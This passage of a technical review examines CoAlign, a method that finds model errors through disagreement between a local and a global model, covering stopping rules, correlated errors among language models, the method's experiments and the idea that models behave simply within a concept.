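where ε is the largest acceptable error rate, δ is the acceptable chance of failure and n is the number of labels so far. For an error rate of 1%, a 5% chance of failure and 20 labels, this comes to about 1,030 inputs.

This long run of agreement is good evidence because of how the algorithm picks its rules. Freund and colleagues assume the true rule is a random draw from a known distribution, so given the labels so far, the true rule and the committee members all have the same distribution. The chance that a committee member differs from the truth therefore equals the chance that two members differ from each other. If two members almost never differ, each must almost always be right.

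CoAlign's stopping rule looks similar but doesn't have this guarantee, because the local and global models aren't random draws from the rules that fit. In the four-feature example, two weight vectors drawn at random from those that fit the labels would almost certainly have different weights on the fourth feature, so they would disagree about it and the user would be asked. The smallest-norm rule always sets that weight to 0, so the two models agree about the feature regardless of its true weight.

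Disagreement-based active learning is more cautious still. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes one such algorithm, CAL (named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner), whose principle is to "never request a label that can be deduced from information already obtained." CAL requests a label if any two rules in the version space disagree on the input. If they all agree, their answer must be correct as long as the true rule is among the candidates and the labels contain no errors, because the true rule is then in the version space.

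In the linear setting, this caution would undo most of the reduction in labels. The examples determine the output for an input only if it is a linear combination of labelled inputs. CAL would therefore need a label for every unobserved direction, which could mean hundreds of labels for a model with a thousand features. CoAlign needs far fewer because it assumes that directions outside the examples don't matter unless the two models differ on them, but this assumption also causes the false agreements.

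*Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) also describes compromises, including committees whose members fit the examples but are as far from one another as possible, and committees whose members train on different subsets of the data. CoAlign is close to the second approach, since its local model trains on part of the global model's data. Training two models to differ would catch more false agreements, but the user would have to label more texts.

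Any stopping rule is also likely to run into trouble. *Activized Learning* (2011) discusses results showing that, for some problems, no algorithm that must decide for itself when it has enough labels can beat learning from randomly chosen labels. Active learning does better on those problems if it only has to find a good rule, without confirming that it has found one. A CoAlign user might likewise have a correct global model well before anybody has good grounds for stopping.

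### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Neural networks don't follow the smallest-norm rule exactly, so the linear example can't show how common false agreement is. Khani and Ribeiro don't report how often their local and global models shared a wrong answer. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of large language models that different teams trained.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors,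 even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and two models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. At an error rate of 8%, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. Because there are only two possible answers, models that are both wrong always agree, so comparing two such models would reveal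 only about 40% of either one's errors, compared with 92% if the errors were independent.

A less similar partner shares fewer errors but gives a person more disagreements to check. The error correlation between the leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so a leading model and a small one would differ on roughly 35% of the pairs. A person would have to check all of those pairs to find a little more than half of the leading model's errors. CoAlign's local model also starts out weak, but it improves as the user labels texts.

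If the local and global models are copies of the same pretrained network, they may share more errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed, and found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. CoAlign's models also differ in their training data, which should reduce the correlation, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

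The harm from shared errors also depends on how disagreements are settled. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a person who could settle every disagreement correctly would have missed at most 1.6%. CoAlign has such a person, so shared errors harm it less than they harm a vote. But it compares only two models, which are less likely than fifteen to include one that is right.

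Adding models doesn't remove every shared error. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), compared with about 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. The paper proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together, so a large committee can look safer than it is. These failures don't all count as false agreement, since models can give different wrong answers to an open-ended problem.

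Confidence doesn't reliably expose shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions and found that each model gave most of the shared wrong answers consistently when asked again. The sample is very small, and some of the questions may be faulty. But if the pattern holds, a disagreement score based on probabilities will also be close to zero on many shared errors.

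*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the most extreme figure, an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because an event that nobody could have predicted causes the same error in every good forecaster.

Some pairs of models share fewer wrong answers than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to estimate how different 38 models were, based on how well their answers to open-ended prompts compressed together. They then measured shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, corrected for chance. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs scored 0.086, about half as much but still above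 chance. The score barely varied with how much the models' answers differed in meaning (0.141 against 0.139). A compression test like this could help someone choose two models to check each other, although the study shows only a correlation.

### Can other concepts expose a shared shortcut?

The local and global models may agree falsely because both rely on the same shortcut inside one concept. Khani and Ribeiro think this shortcut is unlikely to work for all the other users' concepts, which the global model also has to fit. If only bananas are yellow, a model can recognise bananas by their colour. Once another user adds corn, the global model has to find some other difference, and its answers may then start to differ from the banana model's. If they do, rerunning the loop for earlier concepts will find the disagreement, and the user will be asked for a label.

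In the linear example, after the user has settled the third feature, the local model is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the global model is (0, 2, 0, 0), so both ignore the fourth feature. Suppose a second user adds a concept with the example (0, 1, 0, 1), whose correct label is 5. The global model becomes (0, 2, 0, 3). It predicts 3 on (0, 0, 0, 1), where the first user's local model still predicts 0, so the first user now gets the missing question about the fourth feature. The new information comes from the second user, not another model, so language models' tendency to share errors doesn't matter here.

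This works only if somebody's examples vary in the feature that the first user missed. The first few users of a system have little protection beyond the base data, and a feature that matters in only one concept may never come up elsewhere. If each new concept had an independent 5% chance of exposing a particular shortcut, ten concepts would have a 40% chance of exposing it and a hundred would have a 99% chance. Real concepts aren't independent, because a company's rules tend to cover the same products and customers, and their authors may forget the same cases. The correction also comes late, perhaps after the model has given wrong answers for months.

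The reply also assumes that what the model learns about one concept carries over to others. This holds for the linear model because it uses the same weights for every input. A large neural network might learn the correct rule for the second concept but keep using the shortcut within the first. The global model would then still agree with the first user's local model, and the method would miss the gap.

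## What did the experiments show?

Khani and Ribeiro ran four experiments and a small pilot study in 2023. All of them used BERT or RoBERTa as the global model, and those with a generator used GPT-3. Only the pilot involved outside users. In the four experiments, the labels came from Khani and Ribeiro, a stronger model standing in for a user, or an existing dataset.

### Bugs that AdaTest had left behind

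AdaTest's users stop when failures become hard to find. To test whether they stop too early, Khani and Ribeiro fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on Quora Question Pairs. The model reached 92.2% accuracy overall, and they selected the six CheckList concepts on which it did worst.

| Concept | Example pair | Accuracy before repair |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | become more vocal / become more outspoken | 61% |
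| Modifiers change the question | a photographer? / an accredited photographer? | 22% |
| X is the same as not the opposite of X | a positive person / a person who is not negative | 14% |
| Active and passive | Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | 1.4% |
| More X is less of the opposite | more optimistic / less pessimistic | 0% |
| Order doesn't matter in comparisons | tigers heavier than insects? / heavier, insects or tigers? | 0% |

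Ribeiro and Lundberg had already used AdaTest to repair the model on all six concepts. Khani and Ribeiro started CoAlign from AdaTest's examples and quickly found about five more kinds of bug in each concept, with many failures of each kind. Some bugs were shortcuts. For example, the repaired model labelled "How can I become a mysterious person?" and "How can I become someone with no mystery?" as duplicates, although they ask for opposite things. Other bugs were overfitting, such as failing to match "a blind person" with "someone who has lost his (physical) vision".

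GPT-3 wrote these failures too, so AdaTest's search had stalled while there were still plenty to find. That is good evidence against stopping when failures become hard to find. It is weaker evidence that CoAlign searches better, because nobody tested whether AdaTest would also find new bugs if it started from CoAlign's finished examples. A fresh person with another hour might find some too. Khani and Ribeiro don't report how many labels or how much time it took to find the new bugs. Some of the bugs also matter less than others. For example, few people will ever ask "Is Joe Bennett a famous court case?", which is one of the published examples.

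### Interference between concepts

The next experiment measured how much damage a new concept does to an old one. Khani and Ribeiro picked two pairs of concepts that seemed likely to interfere, both of which AdaTest had supposedly fixed. For each pair and each method, they trained one model on examples of the original concept and another on examples of both. They then generated new questions from the original concept, took 50 on which the two models disagreed, and labelled them by hand. They counted a question as broken if the answer went from right to wrong after the model learned the new concept, and as fixed if it went from wrong to right.

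In the first pair, the original concept was that "X" means the same as "not the opposite of X", and the new concept was that modifiers change the question. In the second pair, the original concept was synonyms, and the new concept was that "less X" means "more of the opposite of X".

| Original concept, then new concept | Method | Broken | Fixed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, then modifiers | CoAlign | 7 | 5 | 38 |
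| Opposites, then modifiers | AdaTest | 24 | 2 | 24 |
| Synonyms, then "less X" | CoAlign | 9 | 20 | 21 |
| Synonyms, then "less X" | AdaTest | 18 | 18 | 14 |

The last column follows from the others but isn't in the paper. There are only two possible labels, so when the models disagree on a question with a clear answer, one of them is right and the question is either broken or fixed. The remaining questions must be the ones that Khani and Ribeiro set aside as invalid, outside the concept or unclear. For CoAlign on the first pair, that was 38 of the 50.

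The comparison therefore rests on 12 to 36 questions per cell. On the first pair, CoAlign's data broke 7 of 12 clear cases (58%) and AdaTest's broke 24 of 26 (92%). If the methods were equally likely to break a clear case, a gap that large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. On the second pair, the shares were 31% and 50%, and a gap of that size would appear by chance more than 10% of the time. Both results favour CoAlign, but only the first is convincing. Even on the first pair, CoAlign's data broke slightly more than it fixed, so it reduced interference but did not eliminate it.

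All 50 questions in each case come from the disagreement region, and Khani and Ribeiro don't say how large that region was. Total damage is the region's size multiplied by the share of it that is broken. For CoAlign's data to break more questions overall, its region would have to be about 3.4 times as large as AdaTest's on the first pair, and twice as large on the second. It seems more likely that CoAlign's regions were smaller, since the method is designed to shrink them, but the table doesn't show whether they were.

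CoAlign may also have had more labelled data than AdaTest. If Khani and Ribeiro started from AdaTest's examples here, as they did when looking for bugs, CoAlign's datasets contained everything in AdaTest's plus more labels, and extra labels would probably have helped under any method. They don't give the sizes of the datasets. They also labelled the data themselves, and don't mention hiding which method each question came from.

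### Starting from biased examples

Khani and Ribeiro used Amazon reviews to test an extreme case of skew in a user's seed examples. The concept was reviews that contain "battery life" or "my skin". In the biased version, every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative, so the product alone was enough to predict the label. The base model was deliberately weak, a small version of BERT fine-tuned on reviews that contain the word "install".

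CoAlign started with five positive and five negative reviews from the biased set and ran for five rounds, adding ten examples in each. A RoBERTa-Large model, trained on one-star and five-star reviews from the whole Amazon dataset, labelled the examples in place of a user. It was 98.6% accurate on validation data. For comparison, "naive data collection" added the same number of random examples from the biased set.

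| Training | Accuracy on the whole concept | Accuracy on the biased reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.6% ± 1.7 | 86.7% ± 2.5 |
| Naive data collection | 80.7% ± 1.6 | 98.6% ± 0.9 |
| CoAlign | 94.5% ± 1.1 | 94.9% ± 1.7 |

Naive collection scored almost perfectly on the biased reviews but slightly worse than the base model on the whole concept, which would be expected if the model had learned to judge reviews by the product. CoAlign did about equally well on both, which suggests that it avoided this shortcut.

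The local model was probably at fault. It was trained on ten reviews in which mentions of skin were always negative, so it would learn something close to that rule. The base model had learned ordinary sentiment from reviews of other products, so the two would disagree about a happy customer whose skin had cleared up. Khani and Ribeiro observed that this disagreement led GPT-3 to begin writing reviews without the bias. A poor local model can therefore still help the search find the missing examples, provided the global model gets them right.

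This is the largest effect in the paper, 11.9 points above the base model and 13.8 above naive collection. But the comparison was very favourable to CoAlign. No amount of naive collection could have produced a review from a happy skin customer or an angry battery customer, while GPT-3 could write both. A fairer baseline would have let GPT-3 write reviews from the same ten seeds and had the stronger model label a random selection. GPT-3 would surely have written some happy skin reviews unprompted. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the local model and how much from having a generator.

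The stand-in user was also easier to work with than a person because it gave an answer for every review and could not get tired. Khani and Ribeiro trained it only on reviews with the lowest and highest ratings, where the sentiment is usually clear.

### Choosing from a fixed pool

The fourth experiment removes the generator, which makes it the cleanest test of the disagreement score. Each method chooses 50 examples per round from a pool of existing texts and receives their labels. The methods are random selection, uncertainty sampling and CoAlign. Uncertainty sampling picks the examples on which the model being trained is least certain, so it needs no second model. CoAlign picks its first batch at random and later batches by the disagreement between the local and global models.

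Khani and Ribeiro first taught a single concept, downward monotonicity. The base model was RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned on MultiNLI with two labels (entailment or not). It scored 93.5% on its own validation data and 23.5% on the concept. As they chose more examples, accuracy on the base data stayed constant, and accuracy on the concept rose fastest when they used CoAlign to select them.

They then taught several concepts at once over ten rounds. Random selection and uncertainty sampling took equal numbers of examples from each concept in every round. For inference, the concepts were upward and downward monotonicity. For sentiment, the base model had learned from e-book reviews, and the concepts were reviews of pet products, home goods, home improvement and wireless devices. They averaged the results over ten runs.

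| Accuracy | Random | Uncertainty | CoAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, average | 89.6% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Inference, worst concept | 87.7% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Reviews, average | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Reviews, worst concept | 85.3% | 85.9% | 86.0% |

CoAlign scored best on every measure, but it beat uncertainty sampling by only 0.3 points (three inputs in a thousand) on the averages and 0.1 on the worst concepts. Khani and Ribeiro don't report how much the ten runs varied, so we can't tell whether such small differences would appear again in another ten runs. On inference, uncertainty sampling beat random choice by 2.0 points and CoAlign beat it by 2.3, so most of the gain comes from choosing examples with some care.

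This is also the closest the paper comes to testing what is lost without the local model, and on this evidence very little is. The fixed pool may understate the local model's value, though. Half the purpose of the disagreement score is to steer the generator, which is impossible with a fixed pool. A local model should also help most when errors are rare, but the model for the first concept started at an unusually low 23.5% accuracy, so random draws would find its errors almost immediately.

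The pool is also rather easy. It consists of synthetic sentences from *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (2020), a follow-up to the study by Yanaka and colleagues. In that paper, training BERT on a mixture of the synthetic data and MultiNLI already improved monotonicity inference and preserved performance on MultiNLI, without any special selection. So the constant accuracy on the base data is reassuring, but it probably reflects this dataset more than CoAlign. The paper also found that models reliably handled replaced predicates only when the test sentences had a layout similar to the training ones. A model could therefore score highly on the pool by learning the sentence patterns and not the logic.

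Khani and Ribeiro ran the full loop, including the generator, only with local models. They could have compared this with steering GPT-3 towards texts on which the global model was uncertain. They also didn't test the principle behind the method. One way would be to train the same small model on a concept and on an equally large mixture of unrelated texts, and see whether it learns the concept from fewer examples. They don't report the local models' accuracy at any stage, so we can't tell how well each one learned its concept.

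### The pilot study

Four people, one computer scientist and three with no background in AI, each used CoAlign for five to seven rounds to teach a concept about sentiment or toxicity. All four reported that the model matched their intentions better afterwards and that the sentences became more complex. They continued until the only remaining disagreements were cases they couldn't decide themselves.

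In the most informative case, a user was teaching a sentiment model about Islam. The global model already labelled all of this user's seeds correctly, including "Marco goes to the mosque" as neutral, so the seeds revealed no bug. In the first round, CoAlign found that the global model labelled "Alice practices Islam daily" negative, and that the local model labelled "Alice is a radical Islamist" neutral, a label the user rejected. Comparing the two models thus revealed mistakes in both, starting from only a handful of seeds.

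Khani and Ribeiro describe the study as qualitative and very small. It had no comparison group, and nobody measured the models' accuracy before and after. The users' reports are the only evidence of improvement, and people who have spent several rounds correcting a model may well feel that it has improved even if it hasn't. The study does show that people without AI training could run the loop.

### Later tests

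There seems to be no independent replication of CoAlign and no published comparison that uses it as a baseline, perhaps partly because the code is missing. The one substantial reuse is by the same two authors and a colleague. *Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023) removes the need for a user to think of a concept. Its software clusters validation examples by the model's internal representation of them, finds the clusters with the most errors, and runs the local and global loop on those. The paper describes fine-tuning "a small local model" on each cluster, which is the best available hint about what CoAlign's local models were.

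Before anyone labels anything, the software estimates whether more data would help. It trains the model further on half of the validation examples in a cluster, mixed with the original training data, and computes two differences:

- Generalisation in context is the model's gain in accuracy on held-out examples from the same cluster.
- Interference in context is its loss of accuracy on the validation data as a whole.

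A good cluster has high generalisation and near-zero interference. On movie reviews, clusters built from the model's representation gained 1.1 points on average, with no loss elsewhere. Clusters whose members also had to share a label gained 13.2 points but lost 19.3 elsewhere, probably because the model had learned to give that label more often.

On the question pairs, every clustering method caused heavy interference, and adding data in a trial brought no tangible benefit. According to He and colleagues, noisy labels are the cause. The dataset marks "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" as duplicates, but not "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?". CoAlign's first two experiments used the same dataset. The noise doesn't undermine their results, because the CheckList concepts have clearer rules than these clusters, but it may have made the base model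 a less reliable reference.

Twelve users then each took one weak cluster, two from movie reviews and ten from inference, and labelled GPT-3's suggestions for up to 90 minutes.

| Model | Movie reviews, weak clusters | Movie reviews, overall | Inference, weak clusters | Inference, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.45% | 93.77% | 60.57% | 93.46% |
| After training on one cluster's data | 83.60% | not reported | 65.03% | not reported |
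| After training on all users' data | 83.00% | 94.32% | 64.85% | 93.62% |

The gains are modest, and the test sets are small. The overall gain on movie reviews is 0.55 points, or two or three sentences out of about 436. The weak inference clusters average 88 examples each. He and colleagues write that every cluster improved when they trained on everyone's data, but in their results three of the ten inference clusters did not change. Automatically paraphrasing the existing examples, which takes less effort, did much worse. It lowered the average on the weak inference clusters to 53.32% and overall accuracy to 86.45%.

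Pooling the users' data also caused the kind of interference that CoAlign's checks are meant to catch. The fifth inference cluster rose from 55.56% to 66.67% with its own data alone, but fell back to 55.56% with everyone's. Other clusters gained from pooling. The first stayed at 51.85% with its own data but rose to 59.26% with everyone's. He and colleagues had to give the original training data twice the weight of the users' data to keep one cluster's data from lowering another's results.

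He and colleagues also ran the loop on randomly chosen movie-review sentences instead of a cluster. Accuracy fell below the starting model's, to 78.91% on the weak clusters and 93.17% overall. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether it matters that a local model's examples belong together. But the model already got about 94% of randomly chosen sentences right, so it had little to learn from more of them. He and colleagues didn't try the loop without a local model.

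More recent work still directs people to cases where models disagree, but doesn't use a local model. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority answer was. Models from different companies disagreed much more than models from the same company, and prompting a model to imitate individual experts, using their writing and dissertations, produced little variation. The main study therefore used six models from six companies. The disagreements in CoAlign come from a difference in training data instead, and nobody has compared the two sources of disagreement on the same task.

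## What does "simpler in a local region" claim, and why was it believed?

One can read Khani and Ribeiro's principle as two claims. In the abstract, they expect trained models to behave more simply in local regions. Later, when they introduce local models, they write about f, the labels people want. They argue that a simple function can approximate f inside a concept, as simple functions approximate complex ones in any small neighbourhood.

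The correct rule in a region can be simple when the model's behaviour there is not, and vice versa. Google's sentiment service should have followed a simple rule, that a person's religion makes no difference to the score, but it scored "I'm Christian" and "I'm a Jew" differently. Careless fine-tuning can cause the reverse by producing a model that labels every sentence about religion neutral. That model behaves very simply, but the correct label still depends on whether the sentence praises a rabbi or complains about a boring sermon.

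CoAlign depends mainly on the claim about labels, because the local model learns from the user's labels and is a good stand-in for the user only if a few labels are enough to convey the rule. The claim about models matters less. If the global model's errors follow a few patterns, the generator will probably find them sooner, but a good local model would also expose errors that follow no pattern.

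### Three meanings of "local"

The word "local" also has at least three meanings here:

- **A small ball around one input** contains everything within some distance r of it, such as all the images that differ from a photo by slight changes to its pixels.
- **A concept** is a set of inputs that are alike in meaning, such as sentences that mention a religion. They need not be close to one another by any measure of distance.
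- **A small change to a model's weights** is local if it affects only some of the model's behaviour. Khani and Ribeiro have something like this in mind when they warn that any local change to a model can interfere with other parts of it.

Taylor's theorem and the explanation methods that Khani and Ribeiro cite apply to a small ball around a point, while CoAlign needs the model to be simple across a whole concept. The interference experiments concern changes to the weights. A model could behave simply inside every concept and still suffer from interference, because all of its concepts share the same weights.

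Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) separated two of these meanings in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They trained several small networks, called experts, and described them as local in two ways. Each expert had its own weights, so correcting one did not disturb the others, and each usually handled only a small region of the input space. CoAlign's local models are also local in both ways, unlike its global model.

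### The Taylor argument

By Taylor's theorem, a smooth function is close to a straight line near any point. If we replace the function with its tangent at that point, the error within distance r is at most

(M/2) · r²,

where M is the largest curvature (the absolute second derivative, in any direction) within that distance.

Suppose M = 10. The error is then at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 at a radius of 0.1, and at most 5 at a radius of 1. If the function is a probability, which is always between 0 and 1, only the first bound is useful. The function cos(√10 · x) has a maximum curvature of 10, and its tangent at x = 0 is the flat line at height 1. At x = 0.1 the function has fallen to 0.950, so the tangent is off by almost exactly 0.05. At x = 1 the function is close to −1, so the tangent is off by about 2.

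This argument applies to every smooth function, however complicated, so it gives no reason to think neural networks are especially simple. It guarantees only that some radius is small enough. How small depends on M, which one would have to measure.

Even near one input, a linear approximation may leave a lot out. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) describe a way to explain a network's output by expanding it around a reference input and keeping only the linear terms. They note that the remaining terms are typically not zero, so the explanation is partial. The linear terms do account for the whole output if the network is piecewise linear and has no constant terms. A piecewise linear network divides its input space into regions and computes a single linear function inside each one. But Taylor's theorem doesn't give the width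 of these regions.

None of this applies to a concept, because the examples of a concept don't all lie within a small radius. "Ruth keeps kosher" and "Omar fasts during Ramadan" belong to the same concept but have no words in common, while "I love Islam" and "I hate Islam" differ by one word and need opposite labels. Mitchell makes a similar point in a textbook chapter on learning methods that look up similar past examples, noting that if a concept depends on only a few of many attributes, the examples that are truly most similar may lie far apart.

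By Taylor's theorem, each member of a concept has its own tangent, which is accurate only nearby. One simple model would work across the whole concept only if all of those tangents were roughly the same, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that. Khani and Ribeiro justify using one model by calling a concept "a natural local neighborhood", but they don't argue for this. One could defend them by measuring distance in a language model's internal representation, where sentences with similar meanings may be close together, but this would need to be tested.

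### LIME and SHAP

Khani and Ribeiro also cite two methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. The earlier one is LIME, which Ribeiro introduced with Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME fits a small linear model to any classifier's answers around a single input. For a text, it works as follows.

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with some words deleted at random.
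2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label in question.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Pick at most K words, and fit a linear model in which each of them adds or subtracts a fixed amount when it is present. The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared differences from the classifier's answers.

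The user sees the K words and their weights. To test whether these explanations match the model, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME found over 90% of the words that mattered. But these classifiers were sparse logistic regressions and decision trees, which are already simple. The test shows that LIME can find a simple rule where one exists, but it can't show that a neural network has one.

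Another of their examples shows why a model's simplicity is different from the simplicity of the wanted labels. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. Its behaviour near each post was simple enough to summarise in a few words, but it relied on a shortcut that did not carry over to the web pages.

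LIME's success is also weak evidence about concepts, because LIME makes its copies only by deleting words from the original sentence. A five-word sentence has only 32 possible copies, counting the full sentence and the empty one. Deleting words from "Yusuf prays five times a day" never produces "Leila wears a headscarf". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin themselves warn that a good local explanation need not hold globally, and that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the input.

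*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the input's features. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. To find a word's share, we reveal the words to the model one at a time, note how much the output changes when that word appears, and average this change over every possible order.

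In an invented example, a sentiment model reads a sentence containing "not" and "good" and outputs the probability that the sentence is positive. With neither word revealed, the output is 0.5. Revealing "good" first raises the output by 0.4, and revealing it after "not" lowers the output by 0.2. The share of "good" is the average of these changes, 0.1. The same calculation gives "not" a share of −0.5.

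| Words revealed | Model's output | 0.5 plus the shares |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The shares add up exactly for the full sentence and are wrong by 0.3 if we remove either word. Lundberg and Lee require an exact match only at the input itself, a property they call local accuracy. They prove that exactly one way of assigning the shares meets this condition and two others. Every model therefore has SHAP values, even a model that behaves chaotically around the input, so having them is no evidence that the model is simple there.

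SHAP is hardly local either, if "local" means within a small ball around the input. Lundberg and Lee show that a weighted linear fit like LIME's can produce SHAP's values, but only with different weights from LIME's. With those weights, a copy of the text that keeps only one word counts as much as a copy that loses only one.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region around an input together with a simple classifier meant to match the model there. The paper notes that it isn't clear what region or classifier a SHAP explanation would correspond to. Under this definition, a claim of local simplicity means little unless the region's size is given. A constant classifier perfectly fits a region containing a single point, but it gives no information about other inputs. If the region is the whole input space, the simple classifier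 has to match the model on every input.

A region's size can be measured by the probability that a random input falls inside it, which is often exponentially small when inputs have many dimensions. If that probability is one in a million, a person would have to draw about a million inputs to find one that tests the explanation. An explanation that fits well in one region may also fit badly in another. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) includes a theorem that for any such explanation, there is a neighbourhood where it does badly.

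### Learning from nearby examples

Research from around 1990 gives better support for the claim about labels. Most learning methods fit a single global model to all the training data. Atkeson (1997) surveys methods that instead fit a model when a question arrives, using only the training examples around it. Bottou and Vapnik (1992) developed such methods in *Local Learning Algorithms*. In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalls that local methods beat all previous systems on a benchmark of handwritten digits, with a 3.3% error rate. They were slow, though, and three months later a colleague reached 2.5% with a different method. These results suggest that the right label for a digit follows a fairly simple rule among images that look like it, which is again simplicity near one input.

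Jacobs and colleagues come closer to concepts, since each of their experts handles a whole region. The experts learned to distinguish four vowels using two measured frequencies from recordings of 75 speakers. Each expert could draw only a straight line between vowels, and a gating network learned which expert to use for each input. The experts got 90% of the test cases right, the same as an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters, but needed about half as many passes through the training data (1,124 against 2,209 on average for the smaller networks). Every run used only two or three of its four or eight experts. One expert typically separated one pair of similar vowels while the others handled the other pair. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, also found that such experts generalised consistently better than a single network on many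 variations of a vowel task.

Here the target labels were simpler inside each region than overall. But the training process chose the regions because a straight line worked there, whereas in CoAlign a person chooses the concept by its meaning. Hinton stresses in his lecture slides, *Mixtures of Experts*, that the aim is to group inputs whose relationship to the output one local model can capture, rather than inputs that are similar to each other.

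Some of Khani and Ribeiro's concepts fit that description, because the user starts from a rule. "Religion does not connote sentiment" specifies both a kind of input and a simple relationship to the label. Other concepts, such as reviews of pet products, are only topics. Pet reviews use a narrower vocabulary than reviews generally, but there is no obvious reason why sentiment should follow a simpler rule in them.

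### When a simple rule needs many examples

The main argument against local learners comes from Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*. They study learners that assume only that similar inputs have similar outputs. For a standard learner of this kind, which averages nearby examples and has a width σ that sets what counts as nearby, the expected error is roughly

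C₁ / (n σᵈ) + C₂ σ⁴,

where n is the number of examples, d is the number of dimensions, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A smaller width reduces the second term, which is the square of an error that grows with σ², as in Taylor's bound. But it also leaves fewer examples within reach, which increases the first term. With the best width, a problem that takes 100 examples in one dimension takes on the order of 400,000 in ten. This is less discouraging if the data really varies in only a few dimensions, because then only those count.

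Bengio and colleagues then show that the number of examples needed also depends on how often the answer changes. A Gaussian kernel machine, a common learner, adds up bell-shaped bumps centred on training examples. If the answer changes 2k times along some straight line, the learner needs at least k bumps, and so at least k examples. Their most striking case is parity, which is whether a string of d zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. The learner needs at least 2^(d−1) bumps if they have equal width and are centred on such strings, or 524,288 for 20 digits. Yet the rule fits in one sentence, and a learner biased toward short computer programs would find it quickly.

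Khani and Ribeiro's example of downward monotonicity closely resembles parity. Words such as "not" and "without" reverse the direction of an inference, and two reversals cancel out, so the direction depends on whether the number of such words is even or odd. The rule is short, but adding a single "not" changes the answer. A local model that judged a sentence only by its similarity to the user's examples would need examples of each combination.

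CoAlign's local models may still learn such concepts, because a classifier built on a pretrained language model doesn't rely only on similarity between texts and may already represent negation in a way that makes the rule easy to learn. So whether a concept is simple depends partly on the learner.

### Three ways to measure simplicity

Researchers can turn the principle into something testable in at least three ways.

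| Version | What to measure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Few linear pieces | How many linear regions a path between two inputs crosses | The trained network |
| Few directions that matter | How many independent ways of varying the input change the output | The network or the wanted labels |
| Few labelled examples needed | How many labels a given learner needs to reach a given accuracy | The wanted labels, for that learner |

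Counting linear pieces works only for piecewise linear networks. BERT and RoBERTa are not piecewise linear, so for them one would instead measure how far the output departs from a straight line along the path. In the linear example with three features, the concept's inputs vary in two directions, but only the direction (1, 1, 0) matters if the user answers 0.

CoAlign depends most on the version of the claim about labelled examples. Testing that version requires the comparison with unrelated texts, which Khani and Ribeiro didn't make. Without it, a small number of labels might only mean that the task is easy everywhere.

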